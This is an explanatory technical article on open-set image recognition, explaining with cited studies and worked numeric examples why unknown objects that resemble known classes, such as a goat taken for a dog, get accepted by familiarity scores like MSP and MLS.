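# Why unknown classes that resemble known classes are hard for open-set classifiers

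## What an open-set classifier must decide

Open-set recognition is the task of naming objects that belong to a fixed list of classes and rejecting objects that belong to none of them. An open-set classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that tries to do this with images. It often mistakes an unknown object for a known class that the object resembles. A classifier whose classes are bird, dog and frog may label a flying aircraft "bird" because the picture contains wings and sky, and a goat "dog" because the animal has four legs and fur. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) reports similar errors. Two baseline systems labelled a goat "cow", and the competing methods labelled a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse".

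### Known and unknown classes

A known class has labelled examples in the classifier's training set, while an unknown class has none and appears only when the classifier is in use. Closed-set recognition assumes that every input belongs to a known class, so the classifier always outputs the class with the highest score. Its performance is usually measured by closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test images labelled correctly when the classifier isn't allowed to reject any.

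Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues first formalized the open-set problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They argued that because real training sets cover only part of the world, a classifier must be able to answer "unknown" instead of always returning the most likely class. Sun and Dong give an example with handwritten digits in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023). The training set holds only 0s and 1s, but the test set also holds 2s and 3s. A closed-set model has to label every 2 and 3 as 0 or 1, whereas an open-set model should tell the 0s from the 1s and reject the rest.

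Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write C for the set of known classes and ask for two outputs per image x, a probability for each known class, p(y | x, y ∈ C), and a score for whether x belongs to any class in C. If the known classes are bird, dog and frog, a 97% probability of "dog" means 97% given that the object is one of those three. For a goat, that condition is false, and it is hard to say what the 97% measures.

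Training a classifier on examples of an extra "other" class can help, but Bendale and Boult point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object. Open-set recognition also differs from the older practice of letting a classifier abstain when it has low confidence. Geng, Huang and Chen note in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) that this practice still assumes every input belongs to a known class and only guards against mixing up two known classes. Boult and colleagues summarize the difference in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) as "uncertain is not unknown". If a classifier is trained on dogs and frogs but not goats, a blurred animal that might be a dog or a frog is uncertain, while a sharp photograph of a goat is unknown, even though the classifier's output may show no uncertainty about it.

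A figure by Scheirer and colleagues shows a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary, dividing dogs from birds and frogs. It labels everything on the dog side of the boundary "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls there is also labelled "dog". To measure this cause of error, they defined open space risk as the fraction of the space assigned to a known class that lies far from the training examples. Their proposed classifier minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data.

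That definition deals with distant inputs. It helps much less with a goat whose features fall among those of the dogs, because the goat is then not in open space. Bendale and Boult observed the same limit in their method, which may fail to reject an unknown species of shark because the network's response to it is too similar to its response to a known shark.

### From image to decision

Most systems go through the same few steps. An encoder, which is a network of many layers, turns the image into a feature vector z, the numbers in its last hidden layer. Each number is a feature and responds to some visual pattern that the network learned in training. For every known class k there is a vector of weights w_k, and the logit of that class is a weighted sum of the features:

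l_k = w_k · z

Many networks also add a constant for each class. If the "dog" weights are 2 for a fur feature and 1 for a four-legged outline, and a goat produces feature values of 1.5 and 1, the dog logit is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

A closed-set classifier outputs the class with the largest p_k. An open-set classifier also computes a familiarity score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) is at least τ, it outputs the top class, and otherwise it outputs "unknown". Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, use this rule for images, audio and text, with s(x) as the similarity between the input's vector and the nearest class prototype. They also list three ways the rule can fail.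 In a false acceptance, the classifier labels an unknown object as a known class (the goat labelled "dog"). In a false rejection, it labels a real dog "unknown", and in a misidentification, it accepts a real dog but labels it "frog".

Two familiarity scores recur throughout the literature. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

The maximum logit score (MLS) skips the normalisation and takes the largest logit:

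MLS(x) = max_k l_k

MSP and MLS can lead to different decisions. Suppose the goat has logits of 4 for dog, 1 for bird and 0 for frog, and a real dog has 9, 6 and 5. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are identical here, so both images have an MSP of 0.94 and no MSP threshold can separate them. Their MLS values are 4 and 9, so an MLS threshold of 6 accepts the dog and rejects the goat.

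Vaze and colleagues proposed MLS for open-set recognition because unknown objects tend to produce smaller features, and the softmax removes much of the information about the features' overall size. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) had measured this effect in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* on a small digit classifier, whose feature vectors had an average length of about 95 for digits and 32 for unknown inputs. But this is only a tendency, and a goat that activates the dog features as strongly as a dog does will also have a high MLS.

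MSP is useful for ranking images, but a value such as 0.91 means little on its own, even though it is called a probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established MSP as the standard baseline, reports that a digit classifier given random noise produced an average MSP of 91%. The score was still useful because real digits usually scored higher than the noise.

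Unknown images that resemble a known class can score as high as known images even when the classifier is very accurate on the known classes. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tests a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder, on three collections of plankton images. Accuracy on the known classes was between 96% and 98%, yet 28%, 50% and 39% of the unknown images in the three collections had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.90. The predictions for each unknown category were also concentrated in one or a few known classes. A water sample full of bivalves, an unknown category, would therefore inflate the count of gastropods in particular.

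### Scoring the classifier

Raising the threshold on the familiarity score reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so researchers prefer measures that do not depend on an arbitrary threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random known-class image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unknown-class image. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

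Suppose a classifier gives four known images scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unknown images, a goat and a teapot, scores of 0.92 and 0.40. There are eight known–unknown pairs. The known image scores higher in all four pairs with the teapot but in only two of the four with the goat, so AUROC is 6/8, or 75%. This average hides that the classifier separates the teapot perfectly from the known images but does no better than chance on the goat.

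Another limitation of AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged, is that it doesn't depend on how common unknown objects are. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 images show unknown objects and the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of those. It then accepts 99 unknown images and at most 10 known ones. The AUROC would be the same if the proportions were reversed.

A more practical measure is the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of unknown-class images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. With 20 known images, the threshold sits just below the nineteenth-highest score. If 6 of 10 unknown goat images also score above it, the rate is 60%. A lower rate is better, and random guessing would give 95%. Because the threshold depends only on known images, an operator can set it before any unknown object appears.

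Neither measure checks whether an accepted dog gets the label "dog". For that, Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR), a curve built from two quantities at each threshold τ:

- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known-class images whose top class is right and whose score is above τ
- the false-positive rate, which is the share of unknown-class images whose score is at least τ

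Suppose 8 of 10 known images pass the threshold τ, 7 of them with the right label, and 1 of 5 unknown images passes. This threshold gives one point on the curve, with a correct classification rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering τ moves along the curve until every image passes and the correct classification rate equals closed-set accuracy. Benchmark tables usually report the area under the curve, which therefore cannot exceed closed-set accuracy.

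The curve is most informative at strict thresholds, where the classifier accepts few unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, thresholded its softmax output, and used Devanagari characters as the unknown class. When the threshold let through 10% of the Devanagari characters, the network still accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. When it let through only 1%, the share of digits fell to 8%, and at 0.1% it was zero.

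OSCR and AUROC can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. *SphOR* (2025) gives an example on photographs of bird species. A network with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, had an AUROC of 88.5% on the easier unknown species, compared with 86.2% for a more conventional classifier. But it labelled only 78.2% of the known birds correctly, compared with 88.3% for the conventional classifier, and its OSCR was six points lower. The conventional classifier is therefore the better choice for naming known species as well as rejecting unknown ones.

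### Openness, and what it leaves out

For years the standard description of how hard an open-set problem is was a count of classes. Scheirer and colleagues defined

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

where the target classes are those the system has to identify, in most experiments the same as the training classes. A closed problem has an openness of 0%, and the value rises towards 100% as unknown classes are added to the test. Two common benchmarks show the range. In *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), a split of ten classes into 6 known and 4 unknown has an openness of 13.4%, and a split of 200 classes into 20 known and 180 unknown has about 57%.

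The openness formula can give a negative value, as in Geng and colleagues' example of 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replaced the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes, which gives an openness of 10.6% for the same example.

Neither the original openness measure nor their repaired version accounts for what the classes are, which is a more serious omission than the one they fixed. With bird, dog and frog as known classes, openness is 13.4% whether the unknown classes added to the test are aircraft and goat or teapot and piano. In tests by Vaze and colleagues on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered performance by only about 0.6%, while choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered AUROC by five to six points. On that evidence,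 the number of unknown classes, which openness reflects, affects difficulty less than their similarity to the known ones.

### New classes and new image styles

Open-set recognition overlaps with out-of-distribution detection, which aims more broadly to flag inputs that differ from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats two kinds of difference as independent axes. Semantic shift means that the input belongs to a new category. Covariate shift means that the category is familiar but something else about the image, such as its style, has changed. For a classifier trained only on photographs, including some of dogs but none of goats, a charcoal sketch of a dog is covariate shift and should still be labeled "dog", while a photograph of a goat is semantic shift and should be labeled "unknown".

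Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(X), but not the relation between an image and its label. Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that semantic shift also changes P(X), since new classes bring new images.

Researchers disagree on how open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) puts the two in the same category when there are several known classes to tell apart. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* separates them because out-of-distribution detection only makes a yes-or-no decision and does not classify the known objects. Vaze and colleagues define out-of-distribution detection as covering every kind of distribution shift and permitting extra outlier images during training, while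 open-set recognition covers only new categories.

The choice of test images probably matters more than the name of the research field. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles against photographs of scenes and against random noise, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached AUROCs of 95% and 97%, respectively. Differences in texture or composition may explain much of such a result, even if the classifier's features don't capture what distinguishes a frog from other animals. The classifier could not rely on such differences to reject a goat photographed in the same field, in the same light and with the same camera as the dogs it was trained on.

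## How learned features give an unknown object a known label

A classifier can detect the differences between a goat and a dog only through its features, which it learned for the narrower task of telling dogs from birds and frogs.

### What the training loss rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a training image of class c, with a logit l_j for every known class j, the loss is

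L = −log p_c = −l_c + log Σ_j exp(l_j)

Suppose the known classes are bighorn sheep, tabby cat and hog. Before training, the three logits are about equal, so each class has a probability of about one third and the loss is about 1.10. The network then learns a feature that responds to horns. On a photograph of a bighorn, this feature raises the bighorn logit to 6 and leaves the other two at 0, which makes the probability of "bighorn" 99.5% and the loss 0.005. Another feature, for the curl of the horns or the white patch on the rump, can lower the loss on that photograph by at most another 0.005.

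The sum in the loss runs over only the known classes, which do not include oxen or gazelles, so training does not reward a feature that separates a bighorn from an ox. The network may still learn such a feature by accident, for instance because the white rump helps classify photographs in which a rock hides the animal's head. Whether that happens depends on the known classes and their photographs, not on the animals the classifier will be given later.

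Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, describe the same gap in terms of probability. The loss constrains the predicted label only where training images exist. They trained a cat-or-dog classifier on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds and tested it on other breeds. They also trained a gender classifier on faces of people aged 18 to 59. When that classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong about people outside this age range than about people within it.

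All of the test images belonged to known classes, so the right response was to label them correctly rather than reject them. An open-set classifier should accept a dog of an unseen breed and reject a goat, although the training loss did not specify how to treat either.

### Features that known classes share with absent ones

Qu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *LMC*, call a feature spurious-discriminative if it separates one known class from the other known classes but also occurs in some unknown classes. In their example, "with horn" distinguishes a bighorn from a tabby cat and a hog, but a classifier that relies on it will also accept an ox or a gazelle. In their illustration, the recent open-set method DIAS assigned both animals to known classes with high probability.

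The word "spurious" can mislead here because it often refers to something that merely accompanies the object, such as the grass behind a cow, whereas horns are part of the bighorn. They are a good sign of a bighorn until another horned animal appears. Whether a feature is spurious-discriminative therefore depends on the known classes and on the objects the classifier is given in use. If the ox were added to the known classes, a network that relied on horns alone would give bighorn and ox about 50% each, and the loss on a bighorn photograph would rise from 0.005 to about 0.70. Training would then strongly push the network to learn some other difference between the two animals.

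### The familiarity hypothesis

If training ignores absent classes, it is not obvious why a classifier's logits should help to reject unknown objects. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation, beginning with the classic table of iris measurements, where novelty is easy to detect. If a model is trained on the species versicolor and virginica, an outlier detector can flag a setosa flower because its petals are far shorter than any in the training data. This works because a botanist measured petal length on every flower, whether or not it helped to separate versicolor from virginica. A deep network instead learns its own features, and training favors those that are useful for the known classes.

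One hypothesis is that classifiers using the maximum logit score (MLS) reject unknown objects mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, rather than because the network detects new ones.

In a simple case, each feature is positive when its pattern is in the image and zero otherwise. The bighorn class has a weight of 3 for horns and 1 for a white rump. An image of a bighorn with feature values of 2 and 1 has a bighorn logit of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A teapot activates neither feature, so its bighorn logit is 0. An ox with the same horn value but no white rump has a bighorn logit of 6. If the threshold is 5 and the logits for the other classes are lower, the classifier rejects the teapot and labels the ox "bighorn".

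The ox may also have a dewlap, a tufted tail and a wooden yoke. The yoke contributes nothing to the bighorn logit if no feature responds to it, and almost nothing if the feature that responds has a weight near zero for bighorn. Only a feature with a negative weight for bighorn lowers that logit, and the network learned its negative weights from cats and hogs. The classifier therefore accepts an unknown object that has the familiar features, whatever else the object shows, unless the rest of it looks like another known class. Even then, the other class's logit rises, and the classifier may accept the object under a different wrong label.

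Dietterich and Guyer describe an extreme case in which an image contains both a known and an unknown object. The known object activates all of its usual features, so the maximum logit is high and the classifier misses the unknown object. They suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately. Scoring objects separately doesn't help with the ox, because its familiar and unfamiliar parts belong to one animal.

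### Shorter feature vectors

If an unknown image lacks familiar features, its feature vector should also be short. Dhamija and colleagues had found this for digits. Vaze and colleagues then trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured vector lengths for test images from all ten classes as training progressed. The vectors of known and unknown images were about the same length at first, but those of known images grew much more.

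They attribute this growth to the loss. Doubling a feature vector doubles every logit (if the network adds no constants), which reduces the loss when the prediction is right and can increase it when the prediction is wrong. For a photograph with logits of 4 for bighorn, 2 for hog and 0 for tabby cat, doubling them reduces the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 if the animal is a bighorn but raises it from 2.1 to 4.0 if the animal is a hog. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of clear images but keeps those of difficult images shorter. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network treats images of unknown classes like difficult training images.

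This mechanism is plausible for an object that looks a little like several known classes, but less convincing for the ox. Among bighorn, tabby cat and hog, only the bighorn has horns, so horns make the label clear and the mechanism gives no reason to expect a short vector.

Dietterich and Guyer looked at what makes the vectors shorter. On a CIFAR-10 split with 6 known and 4 unknown classes, they counted the features whose activation exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, known images averaged about 10 such features and unknown images about 6, and known images had more at all but the lowest thresholds. In a plot of the feature space, the six known classes formed separate clusters, and most unknown images were in the middle. These counts are averages over four unknown classes, though, so individual unknown images could still have as many active features as a known one.

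The softmax shrinks much of this difference once one class is well ahead. Doubling the feature vector of an image with logits of 5, 0 and 0 doubles its MLS but raises its maximum softmax probability (MSP) only from 98.7% to 99.99%. Vaze and colleagues found that the length of the feature vector alone worked remarkably well as the familiarity score on CIFAR-10.

In practice, the softmax does less harm than you would expect from this arithmetic. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class reduction of ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues' simplest model had an AUROC of 69.6% with MLS and 68.9% with MSP. Its open-set classification rate (OSCR) was slightly better with MSP, at 51.4% against 50.7%.

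The finding about length also may not extend far beyond small networks. *T2FNorm* (2023) accepts the finding and explains it as Dietterich and Guyer do: an active feature signals a pattern from the known classes, and a short vector signals the lack of such patterns. But *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that in ResNet18, a common network, the size of the features in the last block of layers separated known from unknown images poorly, while the size of those in the block before it separated them well. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write that the evidence for shorter vectors comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the pattern does not hold generally.

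PostMax, the leading method on ImageNet-sized problems before *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, on the ground that unknown images have longer vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern. Some known classes have shorter vectors than the unknown images and others have longer ones, so a threshold on length alone would treat some known classes much worse than others. The familiarity hypothesis doesn't strictly require unknown images to have short vectors, because it concerns the features that count towards a particular class, and an image can lack those while activating many others.

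### Which features go missing

A more direct test must identify the features that respond to the object and check whether those are the ones that become inactive. Dietterich and Guyer did this with PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection in which annotators had outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes (aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train) and held out seven as unknown (bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and TV monitor). Only 3,794 PASCAL images were suitable, so they added about 295,000 from matching ImageNet classes.

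To find the features that depend on the object, they heavily blurred the object in each image and left the background sharp. If z_ij is the activation of feature j on image i, and z̃_ij is its activation on the blurred copy, then blurring lowers the activation by z_ij − z̃_ij. They averaged this difference over the images of each known class. A feature with an average above 0.02 is a presence feature for that class, because its activation falls when the object is blurred. A feature with an average below −0.02 is an absence feature, because its activation rises.

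Presence and absence features can each have a positive or negative weight for a class, which gives four types. For the class "dog", a fur detector with a positive weight would be a positive presence feature. A detector with a negative weight that becomes active when no animal is visible would be a negative absence feature. Blurring a dog lowers the dog logit through both of these types and raises it through the other two. If unknown objects act like blurred ones, as the hypothesis implies, most of the drop in their logits should come through positive presence and negative absence features.

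The contribution of feature j to the logit of class k on image i is w_jk × z_ij. Dietterich and Guyer subtracted this contribution from the feature's average contribution on known images of class k, then summed the differences over each type of feature. A positive sum means those features lower the unknown image's logit relative to that of a typical known image of class k. They first applied this method to image 838, which had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 unknown images.

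| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Loss of logit on image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | 0.050 |

The four effects total 7.526, and positive presence features account for 83% of that. So the classifier's strongest rejection came mostly from familiar features that did not activate.

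Image 838 is the most favourable case for the hypothesis, but the results for all 857 unknown images matter more for objects that resemble a known class. Positive presence features produced nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit across these images. Their effect reversed sign for the images the classifier scored as least novel, where they contributed more to the logit than they did on an average known image of the predicted class.

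Detection accuracy fell as the positive presence effect fell. Dietterich and Guyer did not break the reversal down by class, but some obvious candidates in their split are cats, buses and motorbikes, unknown classes that resemble the known classes dogs, trains and bicycles. They conclude that better detection requires object features specific enough that unknown classes do not activate them.

One limit of the experiment is that blurring leaves the object's boundary intact, so features that respond only to the silhouette don't count as depending on the object. A negative weight is meaningful only if training fixes the zero point, because adding the same constant to a feature's weight for every class changes no probability. In this network, each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes, so a negative weight does count against a class relative to the others. The classifier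 was also a weak detector, with an AUROC of 67.1%.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

They predicted that MLS would outperform the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a feature vector z lies from the nearest class average μ_k:

d = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The matrix Σ, which is the same for every class, describes how the features vary around their class averages. The score therefore gives a feature equal importance for bighorns and for cats, whereas each logit uses weights specific to its class. If rejection depends on an object lacking the features of one particular class, the logit should work better. The comparison also included MSP and DICE, which sets 90% of the logit weights to zero, including all the negative ones. The table gives AUROC in percent. The unknown classes in the two ImageNet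 columns are either further in meaning from the known ones (easy) or closer (hard).

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 88.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| MSP | 87.8 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| DICE | 86.8 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 63.5 | 51.5 |

The Mahalanobis score did very badly, as predicted. DICE removes nine tenths of the weights, yet this lowered the score by at most 4.3 points, and not at all on the hard ImageNet classes. This suggests that a small set of strongly positive contributions provides most of the signal, although DICE also combines the logits differently, so the comparison isn't clean. The advantage of MLS over MSP shrinks from 3.3 points on the easy ImageNet classes to 1.3 on the hard ones, as expected if unknown objects that resemble known classes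 also have feature vectors of similar length.

Müller and Hein's later results weaken the evidence from the Mahalanobis row. They found that the score works well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, one vision transformer accepted 31.3% of the unknown images in NINCO, a test collection for ImageNet classifiers, while a slightly more accurate network accepted 58.2%. The gap came from how much the feature vectors varied in length. In the second network, images with short vectors got small distances whether they were known or unknown, so many unknown images passed.

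Scaling every vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance consistently improved the score across 44 networks. The Mahalanobis score can therefore fail just because vector lengths violate its statistical assumptions, so its failure in the table isn't specific evidence for the familiarity hypothesis.

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look unknown. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL images. AUROC fell from 67.1% with sharp known objects to 54.0% with blurred ones, which is close to chance. The result fits the hypothesis, although most accounts of image recognition would predict some loss from such heavy blurring. It also implies that a threshold set to avoid false rejections can let in unknown objects. A half-hidden dog and a fully visible goat may activate the same number of dog features, so a threshold that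 accepts the dog will also accept the goat.

The third prediction is that if rejection depends on the quality of the features for the known classes, training on extra labelled classes should improve it, because the network then needs finer features. Dietterich and Guyer took 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as unknown. They trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on those 10 plus the remaining 80. Both used the maximum logit over the 10 known classes as the familiarity score. Adding the 80 classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

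With 10 training classes, most features were active on 30–50% of the known test images, and none on less than 20%. With 90 classes, as expected, many features were active on far fewer images, and five of the 384 on at most 2%. This matches the bighorn case, in which horns are no longer enough to separate the classes once the ox is added to training, so the network has to learn a more specific feature.

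I think this is the paper's best evidence for the training explanation, but it has a confounder. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 families of five related classes, so the 80 extra classes probably included close relatives of many of the unknown ones. The gain might be smaller for unknown objects with no relatives in the extra training data.

### Whether the network could detect novelty itself

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that familiarity detection is an inherent consequence of learning features from data that lack the unknown classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were afterwards virtually blind to contours perpendicular to those they had grown up with. When an experimenter shook a vertical rod, only the cat raised among vertical lines played with it, and when the rod was horizontal, only the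 other cat did.

On this view, several methods that look different from MLS still measure familiarity. Generalized ODIN, for example, replaces each logit with a ratio of two learned functions of the features, but those features come from the same kind of training. Averaging several networks, or modelling the uncertainty of one, should bring only modest gains if all the networks lack a feature for the unknown object. Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily hide an unknown object by slightly changing the image to raise one logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later examined this threat for scores such as MSP.

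*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) loosely supports the hypothesis with later tests that varied how familiar the unknown images were. With handwritten digits as the known classes, characters from other alphabets shared more features with the digits than noisy images did. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, unknown images that were shrunk but kept whole were harder to reject than cropped ones, which had lost their overall structure. The paper presents both results as consistent with the hypothesis. But cropping and noise change image quality as well as familiarity, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of shared object features.

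Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept the diagnosis and try to add a measure of novelty. Their task is anomaly detection, in which a single class counts as normal. When that class is rockets, a score based on familiarity alone misses aeroplanes because they lie close to rockets in feature space. They used a type of network whose whole computation on an image reduces to one linear map. They compared this map with the image to get a novelty score, which is high when the map fails to account for much of what the image contains. Adding this score to the familiarity score cut the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

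The gain was much smaller when the unknown class closely resembled a known one. On a test that paired each CIFAR-10 class with its most similar classes in CIFAR-100, the combined score was only 1.0 point better than familiarity alone. New content helps most when the network has no features for it, but a network may already have features for most of what an aeroplane or a goat contains.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that part of the problem arises later in the network. Under their attenuation hypothesis, the features often contain signs of novelty that are lost in the logits. Each class's logit is computed by multiplying every feature by that class's weight for it. Most of these weights are close to zero, because features that help identify other classes should have little effect on this class's logit. An unknown object may activate an unusual combination of features, but this barely changes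 the predicted class's logit if that class's weights for those features are small.

As an example, they compared 40 known images of ImageNet class 389 with the unknown images that a large pretrained network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were hard to tell apart, at 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones, but the underlying feature vectors looked different. Their own score, which compares an image with the class average both before and after multiplication by the weights, was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

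This evidence qualifies the familiarity hypothesis without overturning it. Dietterich and Guyer claimed that *logits* respond to missing familiar features, and the attenuation hypothesis gives a reason why they respond to little else. But the evidence weakens the more pessimistic idea that the network has no information about novelty, at least for large networks trained on a thousand classes.

The evidence that both comparisons are needed is mixed. With NINCO as the unknown set, the area under the OSCR curve for the network in the example was 81.2% with the full score, 80.9% with the unweighted features alone and 80.7% with the weighted features alone. For an older network, ResNet-50, the figures were 69.9%, 68.1% and 36.5%. The unweighted features alone came within two percentage points of the full score on both networks, so the comparison with a class average seems to matter more than the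 exact combination. MLS reached 70.6% on the first network and 62.5% on the second.

These scores cannot separate known and unknown images whose features overlap. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out that this is true of any score computed after training. They also studied methods that try to create a difference in the features during training, by showing the network images from extra classes and teaching it to give those images short feature vectors. This worked well on small benchmarks, where the extra classes had little in common with the known ones. On ImageNet, when the extra classes resembled known classes, the feature vectors of those known classes shrank too, and the network's accuracy on them fell in proportion.

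## Aircraft taken for birds and goats taken for dogs

The two errors are easiest to follow with numbers. The example below is only an illustration: its features, weights and images are hypothetical, and the features of a real network rarely match a word as neatly as "beak" does. The known classes are bird, dog and car, and their logits use these weights:

- bird: wings 3, sky 2, beak 3
- dog: four legs 2, fur 2, dog face 4
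- car: wheels 4

All other weights are zero, and each feature runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly visible).

An aircraft in flight has a value of 0.9 for wings, 1 for sky and 0.2 for wheels, because part of its undercarriage shows. Its logits are:

bird: 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 1 = 4.7

car: 4 × 0.2 = 0.8

dog: 0

The softmax turns these into a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of

e^4.7 / (e^4.7 + e^0.8 + e^0) = 109.9 / 113.2 = 0.97

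The same arithmetic gives the scores for a goat and for a bird on a branch with its wings folded.

| Image | Feature values | Label | Maximum logit (MLS) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | wings 0.9, sky 1, wheels 0.2 | bird | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| Goat | legs 1, fur 0.9, dog face 0.3 | dog | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Perched bird | wings 0.3, beak 1 | bird | 3.9 | 0.96 |

Only the perched bird belongs to a known class, and it has the lowest score on both measures. To accept it, an operator needs an MLS threshold of 3.9 or less, or an MSP threshold of about 0.96 or less. With either threshold, the classifier also accepts the aircraft and the goat.

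A photograph with all three bird features at 1 would have a bird logit of 8. The aircraft loses 3 points because it has no beak and 0.3 because its wings are not quite a bird's. The perched bird loses 2 points because it has leaves behind it instead of sky, and 2.1 because its wings are folded. Most people would treat the missing beak as decisive, but a weighted sum can't make any feature compulsory. Here the missing beak lowers the aircraft's logit by less than the 4.1 points the bird loses for its background and folded wings.

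A larger weight for the beak would solve this case. With a weight of 6 instead of 3, the perched bird's logit would be 6.9 and the aircraft's would stay at 4.7. But the training loss on the perched bird is already 0.04, so training does little to increase the weight.

The goat's value of 0.3 for "dog face" is a reasonable guess. *Lets keep it simple* (2016) shows a head detector inside a trained network that also responded to the heads of animals the network had not been trained on. This example covers only one detector and doesn't show how often such responses occur.

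### The goat after "horse" joins the known classes

Now suppose that horse is also a known class, with weights of 2 for legs, 1 for fur and 3 for hooves. (The old weights stay the same to keep the sums simple, although retraining would change them.) A network that had only birds, dogs and cars to tell apart had no use for a hoof feature. Horses give it one, and the goat activates it fully:

horse: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 = 5.9

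dog: 5.0

bird and car: 0

The goat's label changes from "dog" to "horse". Its MLS rises from 5.0 to 5.9, so it is more familiar by that score. Its MSP falls from 0.99 to 0.71, because the goat resembles two known classes and the softmax divides the probability between them.

MSP seems to be the better score here, although it can reject a horse whose hooves are partly hidden. A clear photograph of a horse has logits of 6 for horse and 4 for dog and an MSP of 0.88, and the perched bird's MSP is now 0.94. An MSP threshold of 0.8 therefore accepts both and rejects the goat, whereas the goat's MLS is only 0.1 below the clear horse's. If the horse stands in long grass and its hoof feature falls to 0.5, its logits are 4.5 for horse and 4 for dog. Its MSP is then 0.61, lower than the goat's, so the classifier rejects it.

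The goat was labelled "dog" because dog was the only four-legged animal among the known classes, so the resemblance between goats and dogs only partly explains the original error. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations*, two detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC labelled a goat "cow", although "dog" was also available.

"Sheep" was also an available label, and sheep are much more closely related to goats than cows are. The closest known relative therefore does not always determine the label. The giraffe in the same paper shows this more clearly, because the compared methods had the same known classes but gave it four different labels. The known classes limit the possible errors, but which error occurs also depends on the trained network and probably on the photograph.

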